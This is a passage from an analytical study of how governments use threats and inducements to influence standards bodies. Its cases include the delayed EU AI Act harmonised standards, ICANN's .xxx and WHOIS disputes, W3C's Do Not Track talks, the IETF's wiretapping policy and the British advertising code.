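Two judgments of the European Court of Justice have made the decision to cite a harmonised standard more consequential. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and said that the Commission must monitor how the standards bodies develop them. This gave the Commission a legal reason to be strict about quality. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that have legal effects, which is awkward for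 the national bodies because they sell copies of the standards.

### The Commission's fallback

A common specification is a technical specification that the Commission adopts itself when there is no suitable harmonised standard. Article 41 of the AI Act allows one if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. A company that follows the specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Article 41 also lets a company use a different solution if it can justify it as at least equivalent, so common specifications are not mandatory, though journalists often call them that.

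This fallback looks strong because the Commission can use it without a new law. But the Commission needs people who can write the specification, and it may also face a copyright problem, which *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, describes as unresolved.

In 2025 the Commission proposed making common specifications available under many more product laws, as part of its Omnibus IV simplification package. In a *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications*, industry groups argued that the change would create a parallel structure and undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. Companies supply much of the expertise in standards committees, so they have influence there, which they might lose if officials wrote the text. The trade board Kommerskollegium was more concerned about timing. The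 Commission was already planning to revise Regulation 1025/2012, and the board thought that expanding common specifications first risked fragmentation and uncertainty.

### Who votes at ETSI

The Commission had already changed how the standards bodies make decisions. EUbusiness' *EU standardisation strategy* (2022) reported that on 2 February 2022 the Commission published a standardisation strategy and a proposal to amend Regulation 1025/2012. Its main complaint concerned ETSI, the telecommunications body, where it said some multinationals had more votes than bodies representing whole groups of interested parties. Companies can join ETSI directly, and large ones get more votes, whereas national standards bodies make the decisions at CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also wanted to prevent undue influence from outside Europe, since ETSI's members include many foreign companies.

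Under the amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request, which projects to start in response and whether to adopt the results. Companies can still take part in the technical work. National bodies already had the final vote on ETSI's formal European Standards, which limited the effect of the change. It mattered more for decisions about accepting requests and starting projects, and for the other kinds of document ETSI could offer in response to a request.

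The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, adopted the amendment in December 2022, and it applied from July 2023. There is no good evidence that ETSI reformed its voting before then. It also had little reason to, because the Commission published its criticism and its bill on the same day and didn't offer to withdraw the bill in return for voluntary reform. ETSI could expect the law whatever it did, so in the earlier inequality p1 (the chance of regulation after a concession) was about as high as p0 (the chance after a refusal).

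The case is therefore weak evidence about threats. If it counts at all, it belongs under "replaced or overridden", because legislators rewrote the voting rule themselves. The Commission got what it wanted within a year of proposing it. This demand was much easier to enforce than a demand for a finished technical standard, because changing who votes took only a few paragraphs of law and no engineering work.

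### The late AI standards

Many of the AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their suppliers must, among other things, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which have their own code of practice.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and issued an amended request in 2025. The standards were due in August 2025, a year before most of the duties for high-risk systems were to begin, but they weren't ready.

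The Commission had the information it needed to follow the committee's work. Seven of its officials had registered as observers, and CEN and CENELEC had to report on progress every six months. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, with how detailed the requirements were, and with how the standards fitted together.

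The Commission's own requirements probably caused some of the delay. Officials considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system. They decided it couldn't, because it used a different concept of risk and had a different overall aim. That decision may well have been right, but it ruled out saving time by using an existing standard.

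Bertuzzi reported on 15 October 2025, in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, that the Commission wasn't considering common specifications. Officials had told EU lawmakers that they had neither the time nor the resources. This is plausible, because resolving technical disputes that had occupied a large committee for years is a much bigger job than pointing out faults in a set of drafts, which a dozen people can do.

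The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC were meeting at the time, and between 14 and 16 October they adopted an exceptional package of measures, explained in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The usual working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. After a successful Enquiry, the standards could skip the Formal Vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

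### The objections on consensus

Several members of the committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which the experts were finding particularly hard to agree on. A smaller group can settle such disagreements faster, partly because it leaves out some of the people who disagree.

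CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the public Enquiry remained open to everyone. This is true, but the Enquiry would have less influence than usual. If its outcome is positive and the Formal Vote is skipped, the committee will deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a mistake in a bias test, the test could still be published unchanged, and companies might use it for years before a new version appeared.

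The International Accounting Standards Board went further in October 2008, when it skipped public consultation. CEN and CENELEC kept the consultation, and national bodies could still stop a draft by voting against it at the Enquiry. The Commission would also check each standard before citing it, though it too was in a hurry. The objection is strongest for disputes over values, such as how much bias is acceptable, because an official with a checklist can't easily tell whether a committee has properly settled such a dispute.

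### What moved the bodies

The exceptional measures could look like a concession to the threat of common specifications because of their timing. The boards may not have known what officials had told lawmakers when they voted, but the news was public by the time they confirmed the measures after the meeting. In February 2026 the European Commission repeated that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards, so the threat applied more to poor work than to late work.

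The Commission had several other ways to respond, but most of them put little pressure on the bodies.

| Response | What the Commission needs | What CEN and CENELEC lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to cite a standard | Staff to assess it | That standard's legal effect |
| Write a common specification | Time and technical staff | Control over the subject |
| Publish guidance | Less time and no new legal rules | Probably some influence |
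| Postpone the duties | A new law | Nothing, and they gain time |

According to the inequality from the ladder example, the bodies should have conceded nothing if they thought that common specifications were very unlikely. But the inequality leaves out what a body and its members lose from the delay itself. Suppose a ladder law takes effect next August, and manufacturers will lose D if there is no standard they can rely on by then. The institute should speed up its work when

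C < (p0 − p1) × L + D

Suppose the faster procedure costs 2 million euros (C) and the loss if the ministry writes its own test is 10 million (L). If the chance of a ministry test is 5% without the faster procedure and zero with it, avoiding that risk is worth only 0.5 million, which is less than C, so the institute should ignore the threat. If D is 3 million, speeding up is worth 3.5 million and the institute should do it, but most of the pressure then comes from the date the law takes effect.

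This seems the best explanation for the AI standards. Companies faced duties for high-risk AI systems in August 2026 and couldn't safely assume that legislators would postpone them. As late as 13 November 2025, CMS saw no firm sign of a broad delay. The boards also limited their measures to AI standards and assigned the drafting group to the most delayed drafts, which is consistent with concern about that particular law.

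The explanation isn't perfect, because the boards could only shorten the delay. Even on the new timetable, the standards would arrive after the duties began, and the Commission would then need time to assess them.

A broader threat may also have mattered. During 2025 the Commission was preparing to revise Regulation 1025/2012, and it had named slow standard-setting as one of the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation. A very public failure over AI would have strengthened the case for taking work away from CEN and CENELEC. *Shaping the Future*, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2025, said that they were already working to speed up, partly through online drafting and machine-readable standards, and that the Commission needed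 to cite finished standards faster.

The Commission also says it urged the two organisations to act. Without a stated consequence, that is a request rather than a threat in the narrow sense. The measures shouldn't count as a success for the threat of common specifications, and the influence of the wider reform should be recorded as unknown.

### The legislators change the date

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The December 2027 date would give systems originally due to comply in August 2026 another 16 months. Parliament and the Council then postponed the duties through Regulation 2026/1744.

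Some governments had asked to freeze parts of the Act until standards were available, arguing that companies couldn't comply without clear technical benchmarks. They overstated the problem, since the Act allows companies to show compliance without a harmonised standard. But a small company would find this hard, and authorities in different countries might accept different evidence. Postponement was a reasonable response to the delay, though the people the duties would protect had to wait longer.

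It also weakened the pressure on the bodies. In the ladder example, if a later starting date reduces D from 3 million euros to 1 million, speeding up is worth only 1.5 million, less than it costs. The real committee may be more conscientious than the one in the example, and it had already adopted its faster procedure. Still, legislators eventually changed the law's timetable to suit the bodies, although the Commission had hoped to make them meet the original one.

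The standards were delayed further. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported in early 2026 that several were now expected only by April 2027, at least three months after the target set in October. The Commission was preparing non-binding guidelines in case the standards weren't ready when companies needed them. In February 2026 the Commission said it hadn't yet cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act, and work on the standards was still under way in November. If the April 2027 forecast holds, companies will have about eight months between the last of these standards and the December 2027 starting date, minus the time the Commission takes to assess them.

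Guidelines are easier for the Commission to produce than common specifications, because they don't have to set new legal requirements. They also give companies less certainty, since following them doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. Guidelines can be useful until standards are ready, but threatening to issue them would put little pressure on CEN and CENELEC, which would keep their central role and might find the guidelines helpful in settling what the law means.

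### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main changes. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it may use common specifications. It would also make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. Companies could rely on interim documents while a committee finished the full standard, and other standards organisations could contribute where the need was urgent or highly specialised.

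The Commission estimates that these measures together would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. No one can yet know whether this is right, because it depends on how often officials use the new options and whether other organisations work faster. Even four years would have been too long for the AI Act, because a standard requested in 2023 would have been ready in 2027, after the original starting date for most of the high-risk duties.

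Deadlines alone would probably achieve little. The AI standards already had a deadline, and the bodies missed it without losing the work. The provision on other organisations could matter more, because it deals with the Commission's shortage of staff. If JTC 21 had missed its deadline under such a system, the Commission might have been able to ask another organisation to draft the missing standards. It would still have needed one with suitable experts, many of whom presumably already sit on JTC 21.

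The new fallback also has to come with a believable promise that CEN and CENELEC will keep the work if they finish on time. If the Commission could turn to a rival whenever it liked, finishing on time would protect them less, and they would have less reason to hurry. The Commission calls common specifications a targeted fallback, which suggests that it means to limit their use. How firmly the final law limits them could affect the bodies' behaviour as much as any deadline.

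The Commission couldn't replace the standards bodies altogether. The European Builders Confederation counts around 600 harmonised standards in construction alone. A rival could take over a few urgent projects, but CEN and CENELEC can be fairly sure of keeping most of their work, at least for now.

### What the standards bodies and their users want

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but think that parts of the proposal could weaken the system it is supposed to improve. In a statement carried by Zazoom Social News (*CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione*, 2026), they called for a stronger system, not a fragmented one, and pointed out that the current system brings together industry, consumers, researchers and public authorities through national bodies. They have an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, but their concern about fragmentation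 is reasonable, because two organisations working on related products might write conflicting tests.

Three groups representing small businesses had a more mixed reaction. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards (SBS), SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the idea of citing technical specifications, which could give small companies legal certainty sooner. But they asked legislators to keep common specifications and the new standards organisations as a strict last resort. A small manufacturer usually can't afford to send experts to several competing committees, so it may prefer a single organisation even if it works more slowly.

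The groups also worried about money. Following the Court of Justice's rulings, the proposal would make standards developed under EU law available free of charge. The groups warned that this would create costs for parts of the system, and didn't want legislators to cover them by cutting support for small-business experts. SBS had a stake in this, since it received an average of €1.65 million a year in EU grants, according to the Commission. The argument may still be right, because an open committee is of little use to a small company that can't afford the travel or the staff time.

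Open-source groups had more to gain from the proposal. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed it and offered to help legislators turn it into law. The group's paper, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), says that open-source organisations and communities would benefit significantly. They often develop specifications outside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, so they could take part in a system that accepts outside work. Their support makes the Commission's threat somewhat more believable, because it suggests that some organisations would be willing to take on work that the established bodies lost.

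Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and either could change it. The small-business groups published a joint position paper on 3 December 2026 calling for stronger representation of small companies (Peixoto, 2026, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*). Under a five-year limit, the case remains pending until October 2031. If CEN and CENELEC later become faster, researchers will need to check whether the two bodies had already planned the improvements in July 2025, before the Commission published its bill.

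### Who gets to watch

The proposal would also add transparency requirements, although the Commission had been defending the existing system on transparency. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the AI standards. It said a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and committee minutes, and consultants to name the clients they represented.

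The Commission replied that it didn't hold this information. The committee's online platform showed which national body had appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct barred participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission argued that draft standards weren't part of EU law until it cited them, so the court's ruling on public access didn't apply to working documents.

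It disputed the claim that large companies dominated. A questionnaire launched by the committee's own inclusiveness group in March 2025 indicated that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it seems because an "independent" expert may be a consultant whose clients include large companies. Counting experts also doesn't show who drafts the text or attends every meeting. Publishing affiliations would partly answer these questions.

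On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. In her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency mattered for rules that would play a key role in applying EU law, and she suggested ways to encourage the bodies to be more open.

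Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request. The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and she didn't threaten CEN or CENELEC with any consequence, so the request doesn't count as a threat. CEN and CENELEC have more reason to pay attention to the bill before Parliament and the Council, which could make greater openness a legal duty.

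## Governments and the bodies that run internet names and web standards

The European Commission can refuse to cite a product standard, but no government has comparable power over a web standard. Governments have had more influence over internet names, and until 2016 the United States had most of that influence.

ICANN decides which endings web addresses can have, such as .com or .museum, and sets the terms on which companies sell names under many of them. A new ending works only once it is in the root zone, the master list that tells computers where to look up each ending. ICANN maintained the records for this list under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve every change. The contract has ended, but American courts and California's attorney general still have authority over ICANN because it is a non-profit corporation based in California.

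The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose protocols include those for email, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) can publish standards without government approval. Governments can regulate the companies that use the standards, but they usually need a law to do so.

### The American objection to .xxx

In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with ICM Registry, a company that wanted to run a .xxx ending for pornography. In August Michael Gallagher, an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, wrote to ICANN that the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails, many opposing the plan. He asked the board to allow more time for objections. Gallagher named no consequence for refusing, but everyone involved knew that .xxx couldn't enter the root zone without the department's approval, so his letter counts as an implicit threat even under the narrower definition.

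The board delayed, then rejected the domain in 2006 and again in 2007. ICM challenged the decision, and in 2010 an independent panel found that the board hadn't applied its own policies neutrally and fairly. The board approved .xxx in March 2011. The United States didn't block it, and the domain entered the root zone the following month.

This threat counts as a success under a five-year limit, because there was still no .xxx domain in August 2010, but it would count as a failure if the limit were eight months longer. It is also uncertain how much the American objection contributed, since other governments had objected too, as had some pornography companies, which feared that a law might one day force them to use the domain.

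### The attempts to involve the United Nations

Many governments disliked the American role, and the letter about .xxx gave them another example to complain about. The UN was holding a two-part summit on the information society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Countries including China and Brazil wanted governments to oversee internet names together, and some favoured giving the work to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

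The United States announced in mid-2005 that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone. That September the European Union proposed a new model in which governments would share oversight of the principles but not run the system day to day. The summit's final text did not change ICANN's role. It created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make decisions, and called for "enhanced cooperation" among governments, a phrase vague enough for both sides to accept.

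In 2009 the Commerce Department replaced one of its ICANN agreements with a looser one, under which panels from several countries would review ICANN's performance. Foreign criticism may have encouraged the change, but the department kept the contract for the root zone records.

Governments took up the subject again in December 2012, when they met in Dubai to revise an ITU treaty. Russia and several other countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, circulated a proposal to give states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but withdrew it during the conference. The final treaty left their management unchanged, but a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in internet matters alarmed its opponents. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed in Dubai and 55, including the United States and most of Europe, did not.

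Even a unanimous treaty might not have transferred control of the root zone, because the United States could have refused to hand it over. Dissatisfied governments could have set up a rival root zone, but the same address might then have led to different websites in different countries. That would have hurt their own companies as well as ICANN.

### An offer with conditions

In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its contract with ICANN. It had long said that its role would be temporary, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made the role harder to defend. The department required a plan with broad support from the businesses, engineers, users and governments involved in ICANN, and said it wouldn't accept one that put other governments or an intergovernmental body in charge.

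The US government's offer to end its contract with ICANN was an inducement, not a threat, but it worked in a similar way. ICANN's participant groups had wanted more control over its board for years, and they now had something the board wanted. They insisted on settling the board's accountability before the contract ended. The board objected to a draft that would have given the groups the rights of a legal member of the corporation, and the groups settled for a somewhat weaker arrangement. Acting together, they can now remove directors, reject budgets and block changes to the bylaws. Independent panels also have stronger powers to review the board's decisions.

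Some Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, tried to keep the contract, and four states sued to stop the change. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016. The case belongs under "changed governance" but not in a count of threats. The timing mattered because once the contract had gone, the department had nothing left to offer, and the board would have had less reason to accept limits on its power. In 2018 the department asked the public whether it should try to reverse the transition, but it did not try.

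California could still put pressure on ICANN because the state's attorney general supervises its charities and other non-profits, including ICANN. In late 2019 the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to Ethos Capital, an investment firm, for more than $1.1 billion. The sale needed ICANN's consent. In April 2020 the attorney general sent ICANN a letter urging it to refuse and saying that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community. ICANN refused about two weeks later. It had other grounds for refusing, since many charities had campaigned against the sale and the financing would have left the .org organisation with a large debt. But ICANN had already postponed its decision several times, and the letter probably made approval look much riskier.

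### Privacy law and the register of owners

ICANN's contracts used to require companies that sold domain names to publish each owner's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Police, security researchers and trademark lawyers relied on this register, known as WHOIS. European privacy authorities had objected to it since at least 2003, with little effect.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The companies that sold names risked a fine if they obeyed ICANN and losing their contracts if they didn't. Two Dutch operators, which ran .amsterdam and .frl, had already stopped publishing personal details in 2017. ICANN asked the authorities for more time but didn't get a general reprieve. On 17 May 2018, eight days before the deadline, its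 board adopted temporary rules that let companies hide most personal data.

ICANN tried to keep part of the old system. On the day the GDPR took effect, it asked a German court to make a company called EPAG keep collecting details of additional contacts for each domain. The court refused. ICANN's permanent policy, which companies had to follow from August 2025, keeps most personal details out of public view.

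Fifteen years of objections achieved much less than one law with large fines. The authorities threatened to enforce an existing rule, and they didn't need to persuade ICANN, because the companies that paid its fees would have stopped following its rules anyway. This resembles the magnetic toy case, in which American officials went to the retailers after the seller refused.

The EU also wanted some of what the register had provided. Its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, adopted in December 2022, requires member states to make domain companies keep accurate data on owners and verify it. The companies must answer justified requests for access within 72 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to put this into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission was still pursuing 19 of them for not fully doing so. ICANN can keep its own policy, but in Europe that policy now has to be compatible with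 rules written by legislators.

### One government or many

The United States could delay .xxx by writing a letter, but dozens of governments failed to move ICANN's work to the UN in two long rounds of diplomacy. Those governments agreed that the American role was a problem but disagreed about what should replace it. China and Russia wanted more control for states, while European governments mostly wanted less American control without giving it to the ITU. ICANN could therefore expect any particular plan to fail, which made p0 (the chance of regulation if it refused) very low.

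The promise was weak too, because Russia couldn't have guaranteed that a concession from ICANN would also satisfy China or Brazil, and the concession might have angered the United States, which could do more harm. These cases fit well with Héritier and Lehmkuhl's hypothesis that a rule-maker has more freedom when it answers to several masters.

Whether a government can act alone seems to matter most, more than how many governments are unhappy. The EU had 28 members when the GDPR took effect, but they had already agreed on the law, and it applied to companies that ICANN needed. Acting alone can also put a government's power at risk. Each time the United States used its contract, it strengthened the case for taking the contract away, so it had a reason to use its power rarely.

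The UN reviewed the results of its summit again in 2025. In December the General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and reaffirmed that governments, companies, engineers and civil society should all take part in governing the internet. It didn't give ICANN's functions to a UN agency. Twenty years after Tunis, the governments that wanted an intergovernmental body had gained a permanent forum for discussion but no power to make decisions.

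### The call for Do Not Track

Advertising companies can use cookies, small files that identify a browser, to follow people across the websites where they supply advertisements. In December 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress that people should have one simple way to refuse this tracking. Its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Do Not Track* (2010) proposed a browser setting that would send the user's choice to every site. The FTC said that either a law or "robust, enforceable self-regulation" could make sites honour that choice. One commissioner dissented, calling it premature to endorse the proposal.

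The FTC couldn't impose Do Not Track itself. David Vladeck, its head of consumer protection, said a mandate would take new legislation, according to MediaPost's *FTC Criticizes Self-Regulatory Efforts, Proposes Blanket Do-Not-Track*. When the FTC published its final privacy report in March 2012, chairman Jon Leibowitz ruled out new FTC privacy rules, apart from an update on children's data, but warned that companies could face tough legislation in the next session of Congress if they hadn't put Do Not Track into effect by the end of the year, as Computerwoche's *FTC Issues Privacy Report, Calls for Do-Not-Track Tool* reported. The threat had a clear demand, deadline and consequence, but Leibowitz needed Congress to carry it out.

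Browser makers responded quickly because they only had to add a setting. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) explains that a browser with the setting turned on adds "DNT: 1" to each request for a page, which means that the user prefers not to be tracked. The signal works only if the companies that receive it choose to respect it, because it doesn't block anything itself.

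Those companies had much more to lose. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American advertising associations, promised at a White House event to honour browsers' do-not-track signals, and expected to have a system working within nine months. By April 2013 only a handful of its members responded to the signal at all, according to testimony at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that month (*A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*, 2014).

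The alliance's director, Luigi Mastria, blamed the browser makers. The promise covered only people who had chosen the setting themselves, and Microsoft had turned it on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. His complaint was fair, since a default is weak evidence of what a user wants, and W3C's final text also requires a deliberate choice. But Microsoft's default doesn't explain why advertising networks also mostly ignored the setting in Firefox, where it was off by default. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, estimated that about 45 million people had turned it on.

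The alliance already had its own opt-out from targeted advertising. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the senators that members could still collect data on people who opted out, for purposes such as market research. The system also usually stored the opt-out in a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy lost it.

### The stalemate at W3C

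W3C set up a working group in 2011 to standardise the signal and decide what a company had to do on receiving it. Agreeing on the signal was fairly easy, but agreeing on the duties was not. Brookman, who was editing the document on duties, listed several questions on which the group had made no progress for over a year:

- whether companies could still set cookies that identified a user
- whether they could collect data for market research
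- how thoroughly they had to remove identifying details from data they kept
- how long they could keep data about individuals, with some members asking for up to seven years
- whether they could reject signals from browsers that turned the setting on by default

Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, interviewed people who had taken part. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, eight in-person meetings and a task force meeting in Berlin, and had listed more than 240 issues. It still hadn't properly settled what "tracking" meant. Members were supposed to decide by consensus, but nobody had clearly defined consensus. At an early workshop, participants had expressed their preferences by humming. The chairs could guide discussion but had little authority to end it, and members could reopen old questions.

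Money affected who took part. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to participate, and several advertising associations attended alongside their own members. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who took part as an invited expert, thought the advertisers wanted many participants mainly to prevent an agreement they disliked. Tene and Hughes caution against treating the industry as a single bloc, because some companies worried more about their competitors than about privacy campaigners. Small advertising firms, for instance, feared a standard that favoured companies with direct relationships with users, such as Google and Apple. This rivalry made agreement harder even if nobody was deliberately stalling.

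Mayer left in July 2013, and the group's co-chair Peter Swire resigned in August. The advertising alliance left in September, calling the group a forum that had failed, according to AdExchanger's *Ad industry consortium quits Do Not Track group*. W3C continued without them and reached an advanced draft of the signal in August 2015. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) describes a late attempt to make the signal useful under European privacy law. In January 2019 W3C closed the group because adoption had not proceeded, according to the notice by Jia (2019). The final text defines tracking but doesn't require companies that receive the signal to stop tracking, and leaves such duties to other documents.

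### How the threat faded

Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill in May 2011 to make companies respect users' choices. IAPP's *DNT bill back due to lack of industry solution* (2013) reported that he withdrew it after the industry promised to act voluntarily, then introduced a similar one in February 2013 because the industry hadn't kept its word. Neither the new bill nor another senator's 2015 version got out of the Senate Commerce Committee, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.913 in Other Congresses*.

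Rockefeller chaired that committee, but his support wasn't enough to pass the bill, although a committee chairman's opposition had been enough to stop the stock options bill in 2004. At the 2013 hearing Senator Dean Heller, a Republican, said that the private sector should find the solution, and Senator Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, worried that small internet companies might suffer. The bill would also have had to pass the House, which Republicans controlled. By the time of the hearing, Leibowitz had left the FTC, his deadline had passed without consequence, and Rockefeller had announced that he would retire at the end of 2014.

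The advertisers could afford to wait because honouring the signal would have cost them money every year. Suppose a company would lose $1 million a year by honouring it, and spends $150,000 a year on fees, travel and staff for the talks. Each year without an agreement leaves it $850,000 better off, so it would gain $2.55 million by talking for three years, even if it were certain that a law with the same effect would then arrive. Conceding early would make sense only if the delay made the law much harsher, or if a concession had a good chance of preventing the law.

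The negotiations may also have made a law less likely. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the early work on Do Not Track, said that the prospect of federal legislation led advertisers to negotiate. In a statement quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*, he added that when no legislation appeared, the long negotiations helped the industry by creating "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process". It is hard to know how many advertisers planned this. Some observers expected a collapse of the W3C talks to make blunt legislation more likely, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy advocates in W3C group reach for Do Not Track cyanide pill*. If the alliance had expected the same in September 2013, it would have had a good reason to stay.

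Existing law also discouraged companies from promising to honour Do Not Track. The FTC could act against a company that broke its own privacy promises, as it had recently done against Twitter. A company that made no such promise could generally ignore the signal without breaking the law.

The threat also put little pressure on W3C itself, because a privacy law would have cost advertisers money but left W3C's role in web standards intact. Harvey Anderson of Mozilla told the senators that W3C was neither the industry nor a self-regulatory programme, and that its work couldn't replace regulation and enforcement. W3C had no way to make advertising companies follow its standards. An earlier W3C privacy standard, P3P, let websites describe their privacy policies in a form browsers could read, but thousands of sites posted false descriptions.

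Do Not Track belongs under "change on paper". Browsers added a setting and W3C published a specification, but most companies that tracked people continued to do so. California law now requires many businesses to treat a newer browser signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to do so.

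### The IETF and wiretapping

In 1999, engineers designing a standard for internet telephone equipment in an IETF group asked whether it should include features for wiretapping. Telephone companies had long helped police listen to calls, often because the law required it, and some older standards bodies had written the necessary features into their standards, but the IETF never had.

The IETF's leaders invited everyone to debate whether its standards should include wiretapping features. Before the debate, they asked whether refusing might weaken the IETF's control over its standards and how national regulators would see a refusal. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few argued strongly for the features and many argued against them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

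In a policy known as RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) said it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards. Its reasons were mainly practical. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so a body that writes one standard for all of them is the wrong place to meet any one country's needs. A hidden way to copy messages also makes a system more complicated and gives criminals something to exploit, even when the police aren't using it. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because its participants disagreed.

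No official appears to have threatened the IETF publicly, so this case can't count as a failed threat. It better illustrates what a body can do when it has little to lose. The IETF had no licence for a government to revoke. A government could have set up a rival body, but equipment makers would still have wanted protocols that worked everywhere.

Refusing was also easy for the IETF because it didn't prevent wiretapping. The IETF said that anyone who designed wiretapping features should publish them, so that others could look for weaknesses. In October 2004 the equipment maker Cisco published its own design through the IETF's document series, with a note that such designs were specific to a manufacturer and not a subject for IETF standards. One of its three authors was Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy. The following year American regulators extended wiretapping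 duties to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. The regulators could fine these companies, so they didn't need the IETF to change its policy.

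## Advertising and press codes in Britain and the United States

Unlike W3C, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can put pressure on companies that ignore its rules, although it can't fine them or take them to court itself.

### How an advertising code works

Two industry committees, whose members represent advertisers, agencies and media owners, write the British advertising codes. One covers television and radio, and the other, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), covers most other advertising. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether an advertisement breaks a code. In about 2010, two-thirds of the 15 people on its council came from outside the industry, according to a government case study, *Self co regulation Advertising Standards Authority*.

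Advertisers fund the system through a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space. A separate company collects the money, so the Advertising Standards Authority doesn't have to ask the firms it judges for contributions. The levy is voluntary, but the codes also apply to advertisers who don't pay it.

If a company claims that its pill regrows hair, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) asks for evidence. If there is none, the ASA tells the company to drop the claim and publishes the ruling. If the company refuses, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) can ask the media to stop carrying its advertisements, and the company may have to submit future ones for checking. Since 1988 the ASA has also been able to refer persistent offenders to a public authority that can take them to court. It rarely needs to, because most advertisers withdraw the advertisement.

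### The conditional welcome of 1962

British law had controlled television advertisements since 1955, but no equivalent law covered newspapers and posters. In 1961 the advertising industry wrote a code for these, and its trade body, the Advertising Association, decided to set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to supervise it. The ASA first met in September 1962. It had an independent chairman, five members from advertising and five from outside, including a trade union official and a headmaster. The Advertising Association appointed the chairman and funded the ASA.

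The Molony Committee, a government committee on consumer protection, had meanwhile been considering whether Britain needed a statutory regulator like the American FTC. It decided that voluntary controls would be enough, provided they worked. A history on the ASA website quotes the committee's condition, "the continued quality and independence of the Authority at its pinnacle". Ministers also welcomed the new Authority in letters printed in Hansard (1962).

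This looks like a response to a threat the industry anticipated. The government case study says the industry realised that failing to protect consumers might lead to legislation, but there is no good evidence that an official publicly told it so. The new body started slowly, receiving about 100 complaints and queries in its first 15 months, according to *The First Report of The Advertising Standards Authority*.

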